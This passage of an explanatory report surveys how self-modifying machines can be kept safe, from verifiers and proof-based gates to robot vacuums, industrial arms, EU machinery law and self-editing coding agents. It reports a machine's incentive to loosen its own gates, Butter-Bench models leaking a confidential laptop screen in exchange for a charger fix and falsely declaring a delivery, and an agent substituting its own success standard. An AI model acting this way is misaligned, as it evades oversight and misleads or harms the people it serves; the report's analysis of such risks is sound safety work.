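This is a real escape, but comparing 87 accepted changes with 500,000 overstates the verifier's advantage because it ignores how much each change improves the machine. Until someone verifies a new starting point, the verifier accepts only controllers close to the original, and half a million tiny adjustments may improve the machine less than 87 large ones. Scrivens calculates that, for a language model with about seven billion parameters, the permitted distance covers roughly two ordinary training steps.

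The verifier works because it checks the settings themselves, in a region that contains no unsafe ones, so the assumption of overlap does not hold there. "Accept if the distance is below 0.05" is still a yes-or-no rule like any classifier's, and a classifier that received the same distance as a feature could do as well. The practical advice is therefore to find a region of changes that somebody can prove safe, which is more modest than Scrivens's conclusion that safety gates should rely on verification rather than classification.

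Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, by altering 147,456 added parameters. He counted an alteration as safe if the model's error at predicting text stayed below twice its starting level, which has little to do with harm. All 50 alterations inside the permitted distance were safe. But Scrivens had only estimated the greatest effect of a change, and he capped the distance at 2.53 when the formula would have permitted about 97. The 50 successes are therefore weak evidence about whether the formula sets the right limit. Of 100 alterations beyond the cap, 92 were also safe, so the verifier would have rejected many changes that were safe by this measure.

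The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026. Scrivens acknowledges that its basic inequality is standard and states exceptions to the main theorem. If the risk falls very slowly, an ideal classifier could in principle meet both conditions, although the ceiling for a fixed number of steps remains. The results assume continuous settings, so they may not apply to a machine that chooses from a finite list. Scrivens also accepts that a classifier may be good enough for about 100 steps or fewer, or when designers confine the machine to changes verified beforehand. Limiting which components may change can therefore make the gate's task much easier.

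The braking formula, the half-metre margin and the figure of 10 metres per unit hold only for the robot's body as it was when somebody verified it. If the robot loses a wheel, a proposal well inside the permitted distance could still send it into a wall.

### Keeping the machine able to learn

A gate that tests every change on data can also fail because the machine gets too good at passing the test. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) investigates when a machine that changes how it learns can still learn reliably. Learning reliably here means that some finite number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule almost as good as the best one available, whatever the source of the examples.

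In one illustration, a machine sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line that crosses zero at most once, so it can divide the numbers only at a single point. A polynomial of degree 9 can cross zero up to nine times, so it can reproduce any labelling of ten numbers, even a random one. A perfect score on ten examples is therefore no evidence that it will classify the eleventh correctly.

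The VC dimension of a family of rules measures its capacity. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible labelling. For these polynomials, it equals the degree plus one. If the machine may raise the degree whenever that improves its results on the data it has, each increase looks justified, but the capacity grows without limit if the machine's scoring keeps rewarding increases.

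Wang and colleagues prove that learning stays reliable if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the versions the machine could reach by changing itself, taken together. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a version that contains a single fixed rule has no capacity by this measure, but a machine that can move to any such version can reproduce any labelling.

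They propose a rule with two gates. A change must pass both:

- The new version's error on separate validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the improvement the designer wants.
- The new version belongs to a family of limited capacity K that people fixed before looking at the validation data.

The factor of 2 allows for the old version looking worse than it is while the new one looks better. Ignoring a constant factor, ε is the square root of (K + 3) divided by the number of validation examples, if the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. With K at 10 and 10,000 examples, ε is 3.6 percentage points. To guarantee an improvement of 1 point, the measured error has to fall by 8.2 points (1 plus twice 3.6), for example from 20 to 11.8 per cent. With K at 1,000, it would have to fall by more than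 64 points, which is impossible from 20 per cent. The test on data is therefore useful only if capacity is limited.

In the first case at most two changes could pass, because an error of 20 per cent can fall by 8.2 points only twice. This does not meet Scrivens's second condition, which requires endless improvement, but it need not be a defect. A delivery robot with one job has limited room to improve and may need only a few well-supported changes.

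The proof applies only if all the examples come from the same unchanging source. A robot that has lost a wheel no longer meets this condition, because the same steering command now has a different result and the old validation data describe the robot before the damage. Reliable learning also does not guarantee safety, since a robot whose error measure counts only late deliveries can reliably learn to take a shortcut across a playground.

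The guarantee also depends on the gates staying in place. A machine that is allowed to edit them has an incentive to loosen them to let more changes through. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the ceiling on capacity. The last option needs a further check on changes to the gates, and they do not claim to have settled where the series of checks ends.

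### Proof as a gate

The strictest limit requires a mathematical proof before any change. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine around this idea in the early 2000s and named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its goal and its own program. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching to the new program now will bring a higher expected payoff than continuing to search for a better one. It may rewrite any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

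A proof can give a kind of assurance that no test on data can, but only if its axioms are true. If the axioms assume full braking power, a robot with worn brakes can prove that a faster driving rule is better and still hit a wall. The proofs also show only that a change improves the payoff, so they protect pedestrians only if the goal takes pedestrians into account. And it may be very hard to prove that a useful change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof requirement and tests its changes on benchmark tasks.

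Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper difficulty in 2013, which they called the Löbian obstacle. It arises when a machine wants to approve a successor that is as careful as itself:

1. The robot's current program, A, does something only if it can prove the action safe, using a fixed system of logic.
2. A considers replacing itself with B, a better planner that also acts only on safety proofs in the same system.
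3. A cannot check all of B's future actions one by one, since B is useful precisely because it will find plans that A has not thought of. A therefore needs a general argument that whatever B proves safe really is safe.
4. That argument requires the principle "if this system proves an action safe, then the action is safe", and A has to prove the principle within the same system.
5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. For any given statement, such a system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only if it can already prove the statement itself.
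6. To have the principle for every action, the system would have to prove every action safe, including driving into a wall. A system that did so would be worthless.

A therefore cannot approve B on these grounds, even though B follows the same standard as A. A could approve a successor that used a weaker system, because A can show that the weaker system is trustworthy. But that successor could only approve a replacement with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for some simple machines, but left the problem open for machines that reason with probabilities, as a robot on a street has to.

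The obstacle affects only arguments that rely on proofs by the successor, B. If the new driving program has no connection to the circuit that limits its speed, A can verify this from the wiring without trusting B's proofs. Engineers can also examine B from outside, using any method they choose.

### What no checker can decide

Outside checkers also have limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies Rice's theorem to machines that change themselves. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita shows that this limit also applies to deciding whether a program's safety status will stay the same after its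 next self-change.

For some self-changes, no checker can always tell whether the change would affect a robot's ability to deliver parcels safely. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any computer program M ends. We could build a robot that runs M to the end and only then starts delivering safely, so that it never delivers anything if M runs forever. We could then ask the checker about a self-change that stops every safe delivery robot from delivering safely and leaves idle robots idle. This change would affect our robot's ability to deliver safely only if M ends, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

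Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even for someone who knows that the current one is. This does not follow in every case the theorem covers. The self-change in the example makes every safe robot unsafe, so anyone who knew the robot was safe would also know that its next version would not be. The conclusion does hold for some other self-changes, such as one that makes the robot unsafe only if its current program would issue a particular command on some input.

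These results rule out a checker that is right about every program and every change, but a gate can still reject whatever it cannot prove safe. Such a gate rejects some harmless changes, as Scrivens's verifier does, but every change it accepts is safe if its assumptions are true. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the results also don't mean that machines that change themselves are unsafe.

Rice's theorem also applies only to what a program does, not to its structure. A checker can determine whether a program has more than 100 internal states by counting them, and it can check whether an update alters the file that holds the speed limit. This is a strong practical reason to write limits on change in terms of components, because checking that a file is unaltered is much easier than predicting everything an altered file might cause.

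In principle, a computer can also check a single finite machine in a finite environment by going through every case. In practice there may be too many cases. Chess, for example, is finite but has around 10^44 positions. Each check also applies to only one configuration, so a robot that has added a module needs a new check. Gumbau Mezquita uses another classic result, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, to show that no algorithm can settle such questions for all finite configurations at once.

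His broadest claim is that, among machines that may rewrite themselves in any way a computer can, only those whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. But a delivery robot that may only switch among 50 driving programs can go on changing for years and keep its certificate, provided that somebody has verified all 50 on its body and the body hasn't changed since. They would also have to verify the 2,450 possible switches from one program to another, since a program that is safe from a standstill may not be safe when it takes over halfway round a corner.

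## Robot vacuums and industrial arms

A robot vacuum resembles the delivery robot that may only switch among verified programs. When it has a problem, it usually runs one of a few recovery routines that its manufacturer wrote and tested. An industrial arm often makes smaller changes to itself, sometimes adjusting one joint by a fraction of a degree, but a wrong change can injure someone.

### How a vacuum recovers

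For vacuums, "repair" mostly means getting back to work. Models differ, but many current ones deal with trouble in these ways:

| Trouble | What the vacuum does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A wheel or brush jams | It reverses the motor, backs away and tries again | Nothing |
| It loses its place | It compares its surroundings with the stored map, or starts a new map | Its estimated position or its map |
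| The bin is full or the mop is dirty | It returns to a dock that empties the bin or washes the mop | Nothing in the software |
| It cannot free itself | It stops and sends the owner a message | Nothing |
| The software has a defect | It installs an update from the manufacturer | Whatever the update replaces |

Only the update changes the rules that control the vacuum's behaviour, and people at the manufacturer wrote the new rules. Nothing in the table repairs a broken part, so a vacuum with a snapped axle needs a person to fix it.

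The manufacturer also decides what counts as a fault, such as a motor that draws too much current or wheels that turn without moving the vacuum. The vacuum misses any other fault. If it measures only how much floor it has covered, it will record a room as clean even when its brush has worn away.

A robot vacuum changes its map and its estimated position more than anything else about itself, and some limits depend on both. Suppose the owner draws a no-go line in the app at the top of the stairs. Somebody then picks the vacuum up, and when it works out its position again, it mistakes the landing for a similar-looking corner of the bedroom. The line is still on the map, but the vacuum now steers as if the line were three metres away from the stairs.

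A robot vacuum's cliff sensor detects drops on any level of the house, with or without a map. It shines infrared light at the floor just ahead of the wheels, and the vacuum stops if too little light comes back. The sensor sometimes mistakes a very dark carpet for a drop, because the carpet absorbs the light.

A robot vacuum that adjusts its own stopping limit can lose most of its safety margin while fixing a nuisance. Suppose its floor sensor reads 100 over a pale floor, 8 over black carpet and 3 over an open stairwell, and the vacuum stops at anything below 20. After the owner has restarted it on the carpet a dozen times, a repair routine lowers the limit to 5. The vacuum now cleans the carpet and still stops at the stairs, but the stairwell reading is only 2 below the limit instead of 17. If fluff caught under the sensor reflects a little light and raises that reading to 6, the vacuum no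 longer stops at the stairs.

The battery is the other part that the software should not be able to alter. A typical lithium-ion cell charges to 4.2 volts and holds less charge as it ages. If the software could charge it to 4.4 volts, the vacuum would regain some of its lost running time. The repair would meet the software's own criterion for success, but overcharging can start a fire. A protection circuit inside the battery pack prevents overcharging if it cuts off the charging current and the software cannot reconfigure it.

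IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances, has special requirements for electronic circuits that prevent dangerous operation, including any software in them. IEC 60335-2-2 adds requirements for vacuum cleaners. In principle, a manufacturer that keeps the protective circuits separate from the mapping software can update that software every month without changing the circuits.

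Most bad repairs to a robot vacuum do little harm. A four-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, as much as an apple that has fallen 18 centimetres. The serious risks are a fire, a fall down the stairs onto somebody, and a privacy breach through the camera that many models now carry.

### Butter-Bench

A vacuum that picks from a list of routines is easy to test, but a language model that decides what to do next is more flexible. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several language models could control a robot. The researchers, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, used a TurtleBot 4. Its base is an iRobot Create 3, which is related to iRobot's Roomba vacuums but has no cleaning parts.

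At each step the model received pictures and a map, chose one action and received the result. The actions included driving a set distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo, docking, waiting and sending a message. The robot's own software planned paths and avoided obstacles. Each of six models attempted each of six tasks five times. For comparison, three people who didn't know the tasks or the building's layout beforehand steered the robot through a web interface with the same tools.

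| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
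| Do the whole delivery and return to the dock | 27% | 40% | 100% |

People averaged 95 per cent across all the tasks, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent. With five attempts per task, one success adds 20 percentage points to a task's score, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The human figure for waiting is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 50 per cent success on tasks that need confirmation and attributes the failures partly to the messaging system.

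The failures to wait come from a poor standard for success, in which reaching the desk counted as delivery. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and started docking six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 per cent on the journey in stages, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line to the kitchen, through walls, and each failed attempt moved the robot a little until it had drifted round the corner. Anyone who judged this recovery by its result would have approved a method that doesn't work.

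The episode closest to self-repair happened while the team was developing the benchmark. The battery was at 19 per cent, the charging dock malfunctioned, and the harness repeatedly sent Claude Sonnet 3.5 an instruction to redock. The model at first responded sensibly, reporting that docking had timed out and recommending that a person check the dock's power and clear the space in front of it. The harness kept sending the same instruction, and after about twenty attempts the model's output consisted of mock system crashes, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. The team could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capitals and emojis after each failure.

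The missing fallback state is a more useful lesson than the musical, which got the attention. An ordinary vacuum that cannot dock stops and sends its owner a message. This harness gave the model no way to end the task, and a request for help led only to another attempt. A rule that stopped the robot after three failures and alerted someone would have been enough, whichever model controlled it.

The team later used the same situation as a test. Models ran the robot on a low battery with a charger that seemed broken, and the team offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information from an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without recognizing that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the text but described exactly where the open laptop was. These examples show that a slow, light robot can still cause harm through its camera,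 though not whether the low battery made any difference.

The robot also drove down stairs. It began avoiding them after the researchers told the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot, but the models often could not tell stairs from ramps. Once, a model steered closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning and drove off the edge. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that nobody can list every physical constraint in a model's instructions, and that models need to learn their own limitations. A simpler solution for stairs is a cliff sensor that stops the wheels directly. It works even if the model cannot recognize stairs, provided that the model has no command for switching it off.

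### How an arm corrects itself

An industrial arm works out where its tool is from the angles of its joints and the lengths of its links. If one joint's zero position is wrong, every position it calculates is wrong too:

error at the tool ≈ distance from the joint to the tool × error in the angle (in radians)

An error of a tenth of a degree in a joint 1.2 metres from the tool shifts the tool by about 2 millimetres, which would be enough to ruin many welds. A robot vacuum can be two centimetres off and only miss a strip of dust that it can clean the next day, so a much smaller error can count as a fault in an arm than in a vacuum.

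Recalibration corrects such errors. The arm touches several points whose positions are known, or a camera measures the tool's actual position, and a program calculates which joint angles would explain the differences.

Wear compensation adjusts for slow changes in gears and bearings. A worn gearbox may have more play, so the program moves the motor a little further when the joint changes direction. If friction has risen, the motor needs more current for the same movement.

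Failure prediction software monitors an industrial arm's current, temperature and vibration for patterns that tend to come before a breakdown, then flags the arm for maintenance without changing anything in it. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary service visit. If the software misses a failure, the factory is no worse off than it would be without the software, unless people have stopped doing regular inspections because they rely on it.

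Continuing to work with a weak joint is the most drastic of the four. The arm can move more slowly or choose postures that put less load on the joint. The experimental arm with broken joints did something similar, but it had eight joints. A common factory arm has six, which leaves only a handful of postures for most positions of the tool, and some of these differ greatly. The elbow may swing out over a walkway while the tool follows the same path as before, and a space limit that covers only the tool would not be triggered.

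An industrial arm's mistakes matter more than a robot vacuum's, partly because the arm moves with more energy. If its moving parts and load weigh 20 kilograms and move at 2 metres per second, they carry 40 joules, more than 200 times as much as the vacuum. An arm also repeats its mistakes quickly. One that welds a part every 30 seconds can spoil 960 parts in an eight-hour shift.

The safe layout around an arm also depends on the arm's condition. If a light curtain, a row of beams that detects people crossing it, can stop an arm within 0.3 seconds, it has to stand at least 0.48 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for somebody reaching through. This distance uses the common safety engineering assumption that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If a worn brake raises the stopping time to 0.5 seconds, the distance should be 0.80 metres, plus the same allowance. The arm may compensate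 for wear well enough to keep its welds perfect while the curtain remains too close.

Wear compensation can also interfere with collision detection in arms that infer contact from motor current. Suppose a movement normally takes 10 amperes, the arm stops at 3 amperes above normal, and each extra ampere corresponds to 50 newtons at the tool. The arm then stops when it pushes against someone with 150 newtons. Now suppose a snagged cable adds 2 amperes in one posture, and the compensation program treats this as wear and raises the normal value to 12 amperes for every posture. The 3-ampere margin is unchanged, but where the cable doesn't pull, the arm now stops only at 5 amperes above the true normal value, or 250 newtons.

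### Keeping the safety functions separate

Manufacturers divide an industrial arm's control in two. The robot program controls how the arm does its job, and factory staff may change it daily. A separate safety controller enforces limits on speed, force and space, and stops the arm if it exceeds one. Engineers call this a protective stop, to distinguish it from an emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button. The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the usual fallback is to stand still.

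ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the whole installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the fences. That division suits machines that adapt, because an arm that is safe with one gripper may be dangerous with another.

ISO 13849 covers how reliable the safety functions must be. It grades the parts of a control system that carry them out, from performance level a to level e. Level d, a common target for robots, means less than one dangerous failure on average in a million hours, or 114 years, of continuous running. Designers often reach it with two channels, so that a single fault in one does not disable the safety function.

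Such a figure covers only equipment failures, so it excludes cases where equipment works correctly but uses an outdated value, such as the length of a tool that somebody replaced last week.

A technician needs a password to change the safety settings on arms from Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer. The screen also shows a checksum, a short code calculated from those settings. If anyone alters a setting, the code changes, so a technician who has written down the approved code can tell that the settings are different.

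The password restricts only those who don't have it, so if a factory gives an AI assistant the technician's password for routine maintenance, the password no longer prevents the assistant from changing the arm's program. The checksum covers only the settings, so it will still be correct after a collision that bends one of the arm's links.

### An arm recalibrates itself after a collision

Suppose a robot arm with a reach of 1.2 metres hits a steel post and stops. The impact shifts the zero position of its shoulder by 2 degrees, which moves the tool by about 4 centimetres when the arm is outstretched. The arm's space limit is set to keep it 3 centimetres clear of a walkway.

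The arm could touch its reference points, calculate the shift and correct the shoulder angle in the robot program, which would make the welds accurate again. But if the safety controller still uses the old angle, its calculated position for the arm will be off by 4 centimetres, which is more than the margin. The tool could then enter the walkway while the controller calculates that the tool is still outside.

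Copying the new value into the safety controller would fix this if the new value were correct. However, the collision may also have moved the plate that holds the reference points. The arm would then calculate a precise correction for a fault it doesn't have, and the robot program and the safety controller would both use the same wrong position. Comparing the two channels would not reveal the error, because both get their values from the same plate.

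So the arm should be free to make corrections that cannot matter for safety and should stop for the rest. One reasonable division, with illustrative numbers, would be:

| Value | Who may change it after the collision |
|---|---|
| Joint angles in the robot program, up to 0.02 degrees from the last validated value | The arm |
| The same angles, beyond 0.02 degrees | The arm proposes a value and a technician approves it |
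| Friction estimates used only for smooth movement | The arm, within 10 per cent of the validated value |
| Current levels used to detect contact | A technician, followed by a new force measurement |
| Joint angles, tool length and load in the safety controller | A technician, followed by validation |
| Limits on speed, force and space | A person responsible for the installation's safety, followed by validation |

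At full reach, a change of 0.02 degrees moves the tool by 0.4 millimetres. As with the delivery robot's cornering speed, the limit is measured from a fixed value, so small daily corrections cannot add up to a large one.

Validation means checking the arm itself as well as the numbers. A technician would inspect the links and the reference plate, drive the arm slowly towards each boundary to see where it stops, and measure the stopping time and contact force. The technician would record the new checksum only after these checks.

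This is slower than letting the arm carry on, and a factory that loses money every minute the arm is stopped will be tempted to widen the first row of the table. That may be justified after a light knock, if the records show that corrections of a certain size have always been harmless. It is harder to justify after a collision, which can damage the brakes, links and reference points at once, because recalibration checks only the geometry.

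### What the EU will require

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, turns much of this into law. It does not cover household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so it normally excludes a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. This exception does not apply to a cleaning robot built for hotels, even if it does the same job.

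Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly applies during the machine's learning phase too. An arm may learn to weld more smoothly, for example, but may not raise its threshold for detecting people.

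For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy, the section adds that:

- the control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space;
- it must be possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and to keep the data for a year;
- people must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it stays inherently safe.

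The law limits both change, through the rule on settings, and behaviour, through the rule on task and space. The third requirement corresponds to the idea that people keep the authority to change what the machine cannot.

Under other provisions, the arm may restart by itself in automatic mode after its collision only if that creates no hazard, and releasing an emergency stop must never restart it. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. Logs of interventions and of safety-software versions installed after sale must cover five years.

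The hardest requirement for a machine that adapts is in the general principles, which say that the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable at the time of sale. Like the American plans for changes to medical devices, this suits foreseeable changes, such as wear compensation within a stated range. For a machine that is meant to find solutions nobody thought of, safety has to depend mostly on the limits on task, space and settings.

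### Which changes need outside approval

Most machinery manufacturers can assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that require third-party assessment. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, only the built-in systems need third-party assessment. The two categories therefore include an arm that relies on a learning camera to detect people, but not one that learns its welding path and has a conventional safety controller.

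An ordinary logic unit for safety functions belongs to a group with less strict rules. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that products in this group need outside assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards the EU recognizes for showing compliance. In practice, this gives designers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety controller.

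The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. A neural network that learned to recognize people before the sale and has not changed since does not modify itself in any ordinary sense. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the network's complexity is the kind of risk the regulators had in mind, and expects most components based on machine learning to fall under the stricter rules. Gowling WLG also writes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, the official name for such an outside assessor. Intertek has a commercial interest in more testing, but its reading is plausible, since even a network that no longer changes is hard to verify. Still, the reading blurs a useful distinction, because an assessor can test the final version of a fixed network but not of one that is still learning.

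Manufacturers complained about the uncertainty. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked for the machine-learning categories not to apply until at least 24 months after official guidance on their meaning was complete. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that machines in these categories count as high-risk for good reason. An updated industry paper in March 2026 dropped the request without explanation and asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

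Under the European Union's definition, a change made to a machine after its sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

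As under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer planned beforehand is not a substantial modification, so the joint correction of 0.02 degrees doesn't count if the manufacturer provided for it. If a factory installs software that sends the elbow over the walkway, and this requires a new light curtain connected to a modified safety controller, the change qualifies. But the threshold is higher than the word "substantial" might suggest, because software that makes the arm faster and more dangerous does not qualify if the existing fence is still sufficient.

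The definition covers changes "by physical or digital means" but does not mention who makes them. This is awkward when the arm's own software makes a change that nobody planned. Compliance with section 1.2.1 should prevent any such change that could lead to a hazard. If one happens anyway, it is not obvious whether the factory, the software supplier or the arm's manufacturer has modified the machine.

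### The 2026 amendment

The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Some texts still give 14 January, but a list of changes by IBF Solutions shows that an official correction changed the date. A note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly after the latest amendment confirms 20 January. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before that date may stay on sale.

In July 2026 the European Union changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act. Without the change, an arm with an AI safety component would have had to meet the detailed requirements of both. Machinery now falls under a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's detailed requirements don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use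 those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganize the obligations without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The Council of the EU has also published the text of a separate proposal to amend the regulation, on digitalisation and common specifications.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticizes the July change for leaving workers in a "two-year limbo". For example, the Machinery Regulation does not yet have counterparts to the AI Act's requirements on data governance and bias. However, the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. The move itself creates a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules.

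Social Europe illustrates the danger with a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a person and leaves no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find the cause. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require such records if the brake counts as self-evolving. But the regulation requires them only to show compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the driver may still have no right to see them.

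## General-purpose assistants that repair and change themselves

The makers of vacuums and industrial arms can list most of the faults their machines should correct, because each machine has one job. An assistant built on a language model has to handle whatever people ask. Suppose the company that runs the delivery robots uses one to answer its customers. The assistant reads their emails, looks up parcels, books new delivery times and pays refunds. Its harness supplies the tools for this work, stores its notes and instructions, and sets its permissions.

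### What an assistant can change

The table runs from the shallowest change to the deepest, with one repair at each level.

| What changes | The fault | The repair | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer | It has added up a refund wrongly | It checks the sum and corrects it before replying | One reply |
| Its plan | The parcel-tracking service doesn't respond | It looks the parcel up in the depot's log instead | One task |
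| Its memory | Two deliveries have failed because a customer has moved | It stores the new address | Until someone deletes the note |
| Its stored skills and instructions | It has refunded the same parcel twice | It adds a step to its refund procedure, to look for an earlier payment | Every later refund |
| Its harness | A tool reads 3/10 as 10 March instead of 3 October | It rewrites the code that reads dates | Every later task that uses the tool |
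| Its weights | It keeps confusing lost parcels with late ones | A training program adjusts the model on corrected examples | Everything the model does afterwards |

Correcting an answer or making a new plan does not change the assistant. The other four changes affect later work, but only the last alters the language model itself. Whether that change is self-repair again depends on what counts as part of the machine.

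Deeper changes are not always more harmful. For example, an assistant can misplace a decimal point and refund 4,500 euros instead of 45 without changing anything about itself.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to what the model reads, such as notes and instructions, from changes to code that runs. The model may overlook the new step in its refund procedure, but the rewritten date reader runs every time the assistant calls it. Changes to what the model reads are already common. For example, the programming assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot keep memories from one session to the next.

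Changes to the harness can matter as much as a better model. Wei and colleagues cite results for HarnessOpt, a program that revised how an assistant previewed spreadsheets, checked its output and recovered when a tool failed. These revisions raised the accuracy of a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on a set of spreadsheet tasks from 30 to 77 per cent without changing its weights. The larger GPT-5.5 scored only 37 per cent in its original harness. A safety test of a model in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another.

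Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an assistant is to supervise:

difficulty = rate of change × influence on later behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

Tallam rates each of the four quantities between 0 and 1, and the 0.05 prevents division by zero. For memory, the ratings give 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or 0.61. Weights score 0.90, while an assistant's written description of itself, which works as a standing instruction, scores only 0.02. The description changes more often than memory, but people can read it and restore the old text. People can also read the notes stored in memory, but they can't easily tell how strongly each note will affect a later decision. Tallam chose the ratings to illustrate the idea and did not measure them, so the order of the scores is more informative than their values.

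### What counts as broken

A customer's parcel arrives a day late in a dented box, and the customer writes, "Please sort this out." The assistant apologizes and closes the case within a minute. Whether it has done its job depends on who is judging. The company might look at the time per case, the customer's rating, the money paid out, or whether the customer writes again. These measures can conflict, since the assistant would get excellent ratings by refunding everybody but save the most money by refunding nobody.

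A correct decision can also produce a poor score on any of these measures. If customers give the assistant bad ratings for refusing fraudulent claims, a repair routine that treats bad ratings as a fault will make it stop refusing them. Ashby could define health by blood pressure, whose limits hardly anyone disputes, but open-ended work has no such variable. Models got the standard wrong even for the simple deliveries in Butter-Bench.

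One substitute is agreement with past human decisions. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected papers, a task with no objective right answer. A high score shows that an agent can reproduce the conferences' decisions, not that it can write good reviews.

One agent in that study kept notes on its earlier versions. The most accurate version had agreed with the conferences on 63 per cent of papers, but the agent labelled it too harsh because it had accepted only a quarter of them, and preferred a more balanced version that had agreed on 61 per cent. Balance may well be a sensible aim, but the researchers scored only agreement, so the agent had apparently added this standard itself when deciding what to fix. Its next changes made it too lenient, and it accepted 94 per cent of papers and matched the conferences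 on only 52 per cent. The agent recorded the mistake and rewrote its instructions again, aiming to reject between 55 and 65 per cent.

Code is easier to judge, because anyone can run it and see whether it passes its tests. This is largely why the most ambitious experiments in self-modification have used assistants that write code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system starts with one simple programming agent and repeats five steps:

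1. A program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A fixed procedure has the agent go through the logs of its own test results and propose one improvement to itself.
3. The agent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

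The agents could edit their tools, their instructions and the order in which they worked, but not the language model or the program that chose parents and maintained the archive.

The original agent could only view or overwrite whole files. A descendant wrote a tool that replaces one exact piece of text. If the text is missing or occurs more than once, the tool reports an error and changes nothing. Many later improvements built on this version.

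After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, which involve changing existing open-source programs. The original agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains did not depend on the model used in the search, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the improved one 59.5 per cent. Both models are now old. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

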